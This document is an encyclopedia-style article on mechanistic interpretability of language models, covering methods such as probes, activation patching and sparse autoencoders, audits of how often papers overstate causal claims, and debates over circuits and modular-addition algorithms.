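# How mechanistic interpretability research reports effect sizes and scope

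## What mechanistic interpretability studies and where it publishes

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by examining and altering its internal parts. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 for work on image-recognition networks. Most of the field now studies language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers often compare the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

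A typical finding pairs a measurement with a claim about how a model works, and the claim can be stronger than the measurement supports. For example, researchers might switch off a few of a model's parts, measure how far its score falls, and conclude that the model uses a particular algorithm.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two adjustments and adds them on, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out:

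new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output comes from several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds in a mix of their information according to those weights. Researchers say a head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

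Heads, layers and the connections between them are components, meaning parts that a researcher can measure or alter. A feature is a direction or pattern in the network's internal activity that is said to stand for a concept. In Rai and colleagues' example, the token "dog" may activate features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. One of the simplest circuits uses two heads to continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", one head records at "urs" that the previous token was "D". When "D" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, uses that record to raise the score of "urs" as the next token.

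### Four kinds of evidence

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property off a network's internal activity, such as whether a noun is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activity, but the model may not use it.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Later layers may never have received that value in training, so the model can perform worse because the input is unusual rather than because the component is missing. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average output or its output on another prompt.

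Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. A researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is", then on the same sentence about Italy, and copies one component's activity from the France run into the Italy run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information that affects the answer. Researchers often measure the shift as a logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Subtracting cancels the effect of components that raise both scores equally.

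A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training minimises both the error in the rewritten activity and a penalty on feature activity. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, describe test runs on small models with dictionaries of 131,072 features. They also raise the concern that features people can understand may not be the ones the model computes with. In a preliminary experiment on a four-layer model, the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey switched features off or doubled them, and the model's predictions got worse by significantly more than chance would explain.

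### The indirect object task

The field's most studied test case is a simple grammatical task: completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small does this. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, using 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

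One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. To see whether the model does something like this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find the heads that most affected the answer, then the heads that affected those, and so on. Path patching refines activation patching by altering a component's influence only along a chosen route. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

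| Group | Heads | Assigned role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Record, on the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the Previous Token heads' record |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry that signal to the end of the prompt and steer the Name Movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
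| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are gone |

The last two groups do not fit this procedure. Wang and colleagues could only speculate that the negative heads help the model hedge its predictions. The backup heads were a surprise, because knocking out all three Name Movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like Name Movers, and the other four behave in various ways. The researchers counted a head as a backup only if its effect was above 2%, and they call this selection arbitrary.

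Wang and colleagues also report what their circuit leaves out. It consists only of attention heads, but the model cannot do the task at all when all the feed-forward parts after the first layer are removed. They also computed a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

Researchers were still using the task in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets some of the prompts wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that describes the circuit's Name Mover and S-Inhibition heads but wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. Wang and colleagues, who made the discovery, worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, and at the University of California, Berkeley.

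### The parts of a claim

An effect size is how large an effect is, as distinct from whether there is one. Scope is the set of cases to which a claim is said to apply, which in interpretability means the models, prompts and behaviours it covers. Suppose a company advertises that a pill helps people sleep, based on a trial in which forty students slept an average of six minutes longer with the pill than with a sugar tablet. The effect size is six minutes, compared with the sugar tablet. The trial tested only forty students, but the advertisement applies the result to people in general.

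An interpretability result can likewise show a large effect within a narrow scope. One of Wang and colleagues' smaller findings is that Name Mover heads copy names. To test this, they took the vector for a name, calculated what a head would output if it attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. Over 1,000 samples, each of the three Name Mover heads passed more than 95% of the time, while an average head passed less than 20% of the time. The difference is large and the comparison is sensible, so the test supports the claim well for names in one small model. However, it only shows what the heads do at full attention. On real prompts, their attention to the right name averaged 0.59 out of 1, so how much they copy in practice has to be measured separately.

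A success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states what the correct answer was compared with. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the indirect object task is 79.7%, well below the 99.3% reported elsewhere. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from a harder test, in which the model must prefer the correct name, such as "Mary", to every other word and not only to "John".

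### Two research communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability. The strictest covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any description of a model's internals. The other two are cultural. One refers to work by members of a particular community, and the other to all interpretability research.

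Two groups of researchers are behind the confusion. The first works in natural language processing (NLP), which studies computer methods for human language. By 2016 these researchers were publishing analyses of neural networks' internals, using probes, attention patterns and single neurons, and from 2018 they had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP. The second group grew out of Olah's work on images and moved to language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 the second group shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing at all, because findings might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities.

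The older group complained that the newcomers kept reinventing its tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, faulted one paper for ignoring about five years of research, including improved baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older group, which may influence their account. The complaint matters for reporting because researchers had already criticised probing studies for lacking proper comparisons, after some probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily miss that criticism.

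### Journals, websites, forums and conferences

The field's first home was *Distill*, an online machine learning journal known for interactive diagrams, which published the early work by Olah's group. Its policy provided for outside peer reviewers, and the reviews of published articles were public. The journal also asked reviewers to check that an article's "high-level description of work matches the results". The volunteer editors, worn out, suspended the journal in July 2021, and it never reopened. In their farewell, the editors doubted how well peer review catches errors and predicted that most articles would do better self-published, after informal comments from colleagues (Distill, 2021). Such comments are quick and often expert, but the author chooses who gives them and can ignore them.

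The Transformer Circuits Thread is Anthropic's own website, and no outside editor decides what appears there. It carries long, polished papers and short notes that come with a warning. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper", the same words it used two years earlier. Anthropic's posts carry unusual weight because the field is so small. In April 2024 its team had 17 people, out of what it estimated were perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide.

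On forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum the only review is what readers write in the comments.

Workshops vary more. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* invites work at any stage, including papers under review elsewhere. The organisers select from the submissions, but the workshop is non-archival, so acceptance does not count as formal publication. The 2025 workshop drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for 2026 specifies double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, for a special track of papers that try to reproduce established results. Two-page abstracts do not go through this review.

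The main machine-learning and language conferences have outside review, and the newer community has increasingly used the machine-learning ones since 2023. *Interpretability in the Wild* went online in November 2022 and appeared at one of these conferences, ICLR, in 2023, so people who read it in the first months saw a version that had not yet been through conference review.

### The absence of an enforced standard

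These venues share no rule on how to report an effect or state its scope. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, say that the field has grown without widely enforced standards for auditing experiments. Where guidance exists, it tends to be optional. For example, one 2026 workshop call on the website of the ACL, the main professional body for language-processing research, "encourages" authors to report effect sizes and use random baselines.

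Some researchers think this looseness suits a young science. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay Anthropic posted in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argue that most scientists train in mature fields, where everyone knows what the standard measurements mean. Interpretability has no such agreement, even on whether "features" are the right thing to look for. A paper that invents a metric and measures it precisely may look rigorous even if the metric tracks nothing of interest. They report that in their own laboratory, summary statistics made one way of training autoencoders look promising until someone inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading.

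Olah and Jermyn put more trust in patterns too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, he needed no error bars, and his drawing would have been just as convincing if he had picked the best specimen out of hundreds. They concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" this way. They also do not dwell on a limit of the example, which is that one good drawing can show that cells exist, but not how much of a plant consists of them or whether animals have them too. Those are questions of effect size and scope, and a sentence such as "the model uses this algorithm" usually implies something about both.

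Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from starting out free-form, but they believe interpretability now has enough experience to begin setting minimum requirements. Olah and Jermyn's argument is strongest against a standard that prescribes a particular metric, and much weaker against one that requires authors to report which models and prompts they tested.

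## How the wording of claims compares with the evidence behind them

The claims "the model represents refusal in this layer" and "a probe can read refusal off this layer" might rest on the same experiment, but only the second describes what the researchers measured. In 2026, two groups tried to count how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports in this way, and both used standards from the study of cause and effect.

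### Three levels of causal evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to interpretability, using the example of a chatbot refusing a harmful request.

Association concerns what goes along with what. A researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and trains a probe to tell the two groups apart from the activity *h* in some layer. If the probe works, knowing *h* changes the probability of a refusal, *y*:

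p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

This supports the sentence "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal". For example, an earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary, and that signal could be readable from this layer even if it triggers the refusal by another route.

Intervention means changing something and watching the result. The researcher sets the activity to a chosen value *h′* and compares the refusal rate with the usual one. Pearl writes "do" for a value that the experimenter imposes:

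p(y | do(h = h′)) compared with p(y)

If a model's refusals differ with and without an intervention on one part of it, that supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this part is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same intervention would work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds on one prompt, a researcher might ask what change in the model's internal activity would have made it refuse. A good answer supports a claim about that run only. Extending the claim to other prompts also requires a theory of how the network's parts depend on one another.

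Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which seems too strong for the simplest cases. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without a change, and compare the outputs, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. Joshi and colleagues also say it is an open question when activation patching amounts to counterfactual reasoning. Their third level, which covers counterfactual claims, is demanding in practice mainly because it also includes claims of necessity and uniqueness.

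### What verbs and articles imply

To compare wording with evidence, Joshi and colleagues drew up a codebook that assigns both methods and phrases to a level.

| Level | Methods that reach it | Wording that implies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probes, attention patterns, noting which autoencoder features are active | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| 2. Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering (adding a direction to the activity to change behaviour) | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
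| 3. Counterfactual | Tests of necessity or uniqueness, tests of whether a proposed mechanism fully explains a behaviour | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "controls", "the circuit" |

"Mediates" means that an effect passes through a component, which an intervention can show. "Encodes" suggests that the component holds the information in a form the model uses. "A circuit" means that at least one set of components can perform the task, while "the circuit" can imply that no other set does.

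That difference is real in the indirect object task, because the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found mean that more than one set of components can produce the answer. The researchers cautiously write of "a circuit", but they also claim that it "implements" a three-step algorithm. That is a stronger claim than saying that ablating or patching its heads changes the score.

### An audit of 186 claims

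Joshi and colleagues applied the codebook to 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, which they chose to cover the main methods rather than at random. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper, copied out its claims and gave each claim two levels, one for the method and one for the wording. The score is the distance between them, and wording weaker than the method counts as zero:

gap = max(0, level of wording − level of method)

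A probing result that authors report with "encodes" therefore scores 3 − 1 = 2.

The model extracted 186 claims, of which 185 were scored. Of these, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%) were worded more strongly than their evidence supported. The wording was one level above the evidence for 76 claims, which typically described patching results in the language of mechanisms, and two levels above for the other 23.

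Some of these gaps may be conventions of wording. Authors who write "the circuit" may mean the one they found. Joshi and colleagues identified 12 claims whose gap depended only on such conventions, and when they counted these as having no gap, the rate fell to 47.0%.

The rate was almost the same in abstracts (72 of 135 claims, or 53.3%) as elsewhere in the papers (27 of 51, or 52.9%). Joshi and colleagues conclude that strong wording is a convention across the field and not a side effect of short abstracts. However, 51 claims are too few to rule out a difference of ten percentage points. The coding also ignored hedges, so it could not detect when a paper states a claim boldly in the abstract and qualifies it later, which Joshi and colleagues say is common.

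Rates differed more between types of paper. The figures below average the rates of the individual papers.

| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims worded above their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Locating where a model keeps knowledge | 3 | 50% |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
| Applied work and deployed systems | 7 | 35% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |

Three of the groups have seven papers or fewer, so their order could easily change in a larger sample. But the rate for applied work may be low because engineers who report that a probe "fails to generalise" are describing how well a tool works and have little need for verbs such as "computes".

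### How much the 53.5% depends on the coder

People had a limited role in the audit. They defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction, and most errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared.

Joshi and colleagues then had seven language models classify the same claims independently. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method but only 0.56 for the level of the wording, below the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for only 34.4% of claims.

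The results varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3 judged 34.4% of claims to be worded more strongly than the evidence supports, and Mistral Large judged 65.6% to be. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 53.5% in the original session, where it had search tools and human oversight, and 41.9% when it repeated the task through an automated pipeline with one fixed prompt. The 95% interval covers only the variation between papers, so it understates the uncertainty. All seven models also worked from claims Claude had already picked out, so their agreement doesn't show whether another reader would have picked the same ones.

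The codebook conflicts with other parts of the paper in two places. It puts "encodes" at the third level, but a checklist for authors in the same paper puts "X encodes Y" at the first. A probing claim that uses the verb therefore has a gap of two levels under the codebook and no gap under the checklist. Joshi and colleagues also explain that moving from "a mechanism" to "the mechanism" is a failure to rule out alternatives, not a mismatch of levels, but the codebook scores it as a gap of one level.

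Joshi and colleagues also gave no credit for hedges. They counted "may encode" the same as "encodes" and disregarded qualifications later in the paper. They chose this rule because they wanted to measure what a hurried reader or a policymaker might take away. They found an explicit hedge noted for only 3 of the 99 claims with a gap.

The audit warns against citing the rate of overstated claims as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One of its examples is a paper that describes an algorithm in very strong terms, and several groups have since replicated that paper's results. The audit supports the more modest conclusion that claims are often stronger than the methods behind them. Even the most lenient of the seven models judged this to be true of about a third of the claims, though nobody can yet give a precise rate.

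### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

A claim can use the right verb and still rest on an experiment that fits more than one explanation. If ablating a head halves a model's score, a researcher who concludes that the head performs the task has to assume that the ablation did not disturb or activate other pathways, and that the score measures the behaviour being studied. Economists call these identification assumptions and normally state them when they make a causal claim.

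Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for similar statements in interpretability papers as part of their argument that authors should have to disclose them. They distinguish identification from validation. A high faithfulness score validates a circuit but does not identify it, since a different circuit might score just as well.

Their first audit covered ten papers that they selected, and one person coded all of them. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five presented a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two issues, and three did so with caveats. The other two kept the issues separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

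Two coders then examined 30 papers, using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no paper with a section on identification assumptions. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers offered a validation score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

The zero out of 30 means little, because a coder cannot tell from an abstract whether the paper has such a section. The zero out of ten is based on the papers themselves, but it mostly shows that interpretability has not adopted a convention from economics. The count of validation scores is more informative but less certain. The coders agreed on it for 77% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.26 for whether papers disclosed any assumptions. Lin and Liu treat that low figure as further evidence that papers state their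 assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule or the missing text could explain it just as well.

Several of Lin and Liu's descriptions of the audited work are also wrong. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but Wang and colleagues tested every head in GPT-2 small for a direct effect on the output, and their circuit has 26 heads. Lin and Liu also write that the experiments in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-2, but those experiments used a one-layer language model.

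Lin and Liu make a more serious error about parallel pathways. They say that Wang and colleagues "never engaged" with this concern, which they credit to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). That paper appeared a year after Wang and colleagues published their circuit. Wang and colleagues had already reported the backup heads and warned that ablation can change which structure a researcher finds. They had also tested whether their circuit was complete, meaning that it contains everything the model uses for the task, and they state that it "fails to pass the most challenging tests". Makelov and colleagues raise the narrower concern that a patch can itself switch on a pathway the model does not normally use.

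### How a patch can work without finding the mechanism

Researchers often suspect that a concept occupies just one direction in a component's activity, and so they patch only that direction. Let *a* be the activity on the prompt under test, *a′* the activity on another prompt, and *v* a vector of length one that marks the direction. The patch replaces the part of *a* that lies along *v* and leaves the rest alone:

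patched a = a + (a′·v − a·v) v

One way to find *v* is distributed alignment search, a training procedure that adjusts the direction until the patch changes the model's answer as intended.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can mislead with a network of three internal units that copies its input. For an input *x*, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activity from a run on 5.

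| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, unit 3 patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along units 1 and 2 equally | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5. In the last row, the difference between the two runs comes entirely from unit 1, which cannot affect the output. Because the direction combines units 1 and 2, the patch spreads that difference over both. Unit 2 moves from 0 to 2, a value it never takes in normal use, and adds 4 to the output. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that units 1 and 2 store the input.

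Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They looked for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, information that the S-Inhibition heads pass to the Name Movers. They searched between those heads, both inside a feed-forward layer that Wang and colleagues had given no significant role and in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A figure above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average, and a negative figure means that the patch increased the right name's lead.

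| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activity at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, where "disconnected" means the part that the Name Movers' attention cannot read, the three patches have similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so memorised examples do not explain the result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the search does not depend on anything the layer has learned.

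Such directions are probably common, because a feed-forward layer has more internal values than outputs. This one has 3,072 internal values but writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions have no effect on the output.

### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, a method several of them helped develop. They reject the word "illusion" and regard the directions Makelov et al. describe as an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

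One of their objections is that the test would also reject unit 3, which does carry the signal in the small network. When they remove the disconnected part of that direction, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter. Rescaling it to length one brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because its remaining part points the same way, so the test cannot separate the two directions in such a simple network. Makelov and colleagues also concede that their labels for the three units are artificial, since a change of coordinates can swap the units' roles.

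The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The feed-forward patch removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues consider this result a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a fall in the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would also count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that an effect of this size matters, because several components often share a task and three such effects together would reverse the answer.

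Makelov and colleagues reported similar results for factual recall, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger here, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and may only insert one particular answer.

The two groups disagree less about the original example than their argument suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same numbers, with the patch succeeding in about 4% of cases in the feed-forward layer and 70% in the residual stream. They conclude that the feed-forward layer holds hardly any information about the order of the names. Neither group would therefore accept the claim "this layer encodes name order", although a researcher who had seen only the 46.7% figure might have made it.

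Makelov and colleagues admit that the true mechanism has no settled definition. The layer could contain two genuine signals that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, partly because their argument implies that a similar direction exists in every feed-forward layer between two communicating heads, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part.

### Features that change with dictionary size

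Claims about features raise a similar problem, because the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on how many it is set to learn. Bricken and colleagues noticed this in 2023. One of their features responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger autoencoder, it split into three features: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They compared the features' directions, counting two features as a match if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was above 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest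 counterpart had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding the unmatched features to the smallest dictionary cut its error in reproducing the model's activity by almost 10%, which shows that they carried information it had been missing.

However, larger dictionaries can combine features that smaller ones keep separate, so they are not simply more complete. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. Because training rewards having few active features, it favours the combinations even though they add no information.

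Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a further autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. These breakdowns account for 55% of the variation in the directions, so they are only approximate. They are still informative, because a language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

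When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the features matched. Lin and Liu cite this work as evidence that an autoencoder's features are "arbitrary up to rotation", which the results do not support. The features are fairly stable once a researcher has fixed the size, but the choice of size is subjective. "This dictionary of 49,152 features has one for Einstein" is therefore a safer claim than "GPT-2 small has a feature for Einstein". Leask and colleagues studied only two models and none of the largest dictionaries, and they leave open whether another method could find a single correct set of features.

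## Claims that a model has discovered a human algorithm

The boldest claims in interpretability name a whole procedure, such as trigonometry, matrix multiplication or gradient descent, and say that a network has learned it. A claim of this kind can mean any of three things:

- The network's outputs match the algorithm's outputs.
- Quantities inside the network resemble the algorithm's intermediate steps.
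- The network carries out that algorithm and no other.

Papers often treat producing the same answers as a human algorithm, passing through the same intermediate values, and following the same procedure as one claim, although each needs different evidence. Suppose a child answers 56 to 7 × 8. The right answer alone doesn't show how she got it. If she mutters "8, 16, 24, 32" first, she may be adding eights, or she may be reciting a memorised list that contains the same numbers. A teacher could test whether she can add repeatedly by asking her to count up in 83s, a list she is unlikely to have memorised.

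The neuroscientist David Marr separated descriptions of a system into three levels. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as the computational level (what problem the system solves), the algorithmic level (how it solves it) and the implementational level (how the solution is physically realised). In a neural network, researchers measure the implementational level, which consists of weights and activity. "The model uses this algorithm" is a claim about the algorithmic level, so researchers always have to infer it. Showing that the model's outputs match the algorithm's establishes only what problem the model solves, not how it solves it.

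The inference that a model has discovered a human algorithm can fail because several algorithms may fit the same measurements. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests cannot distinguish. A new kind of test can distinguish between explanations in the class, as happened with an arithmetic problem that researchers often study.

### Modular addition as trigonometry

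Modular addition is addition on a clock face: three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. One way to do it is to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. For a modulus P and a whole number k, let w = 2πk/P. Then two identities from school trigonometry give the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

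A third identity scores each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. On a clock face with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The first two identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which belong to 30°, the angle for 1. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, but its neighbour 2 scores almost as much, at 0.87. Adding the scores for a second frequency, k = 5, widens the gap. The right answer then scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1.

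Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the others, then began to get nearly all of them right after about 10,000 rounds of training. This delayed success is known as "grokking". The researchers say in the abstract that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks", and in the main text they present three identities as that algorithm.

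The evidence is unusually thorough. The vectors for the input numbers consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The other main results are about the feed-forward neurons, the logits and the loss (the error that training minimises).

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Approximate the logits by cosine waves in a + b − c at the five frequencies | The waves explain 95% of the variance |
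| Approximate each of the 512 neurons by sines, cosines and their products at one frequency | For 433 neurons, the formula explains over 85% of the variance |
| Replace those 433 neurons with their formulas | Loss rises by 3% and accuracy stays the same |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the logits | Loss falls by 70% |
| Remove the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the logits | Loss becomes worse than for random guessing |

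Removing the frequencies outside the algorithm improves the network's performance, which is hard to explain if the waves are a side effect of something else. The tests establish the start and end of the calculation well. The network turns inputs into sines and cosines, and its feed-forward activity contains approximate sines and cosines of the sum, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained in each direction. The evidence is weaker for the multiplication in between, where the algorithm fits individual neurons less closely.

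Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar results for other prime moduli, amounts of training data and numbers of layers. Their evidence supports the claim that small transformers trained on modular addition compute sines and cosines of the sum at a few frequencies and use them to choose the answer. This claim leaves open how the networks get from the inputs to the sum.

### A second algorithm with the same waves

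Five months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described another way to do that step. The paper calls adding angles the Clock algorithm. In the alternative, the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 0 and 1, 10 and 3, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie at an angle of 15°, and the midpoint of the third lies directly opposite, at 195°, so all three fall on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line is closest to the midpoint, like checking which slice of a pizza the midpoint is in. This requires only averages and absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily, whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs.

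The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is far from the centre, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is almost four times closer to it, so the signal is weaker. Numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, have their midpoint exactly at the centre, where all the lines meet. The two algorithms therefore predict different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

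Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add modulo 59 and compared them on several measures. One had ordinary attention, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied, and the other had attention fixed at a constant value.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects on the output (the Pizza predicts 100%) | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance, which is low if scores depend on the gap between the inputs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
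| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

In the network with constant attention, after the researchers isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like good support for the Clock. Nanda and colleagues reported a higher figure, 95%, but for a different network and before anyone had proposed a rival formula.

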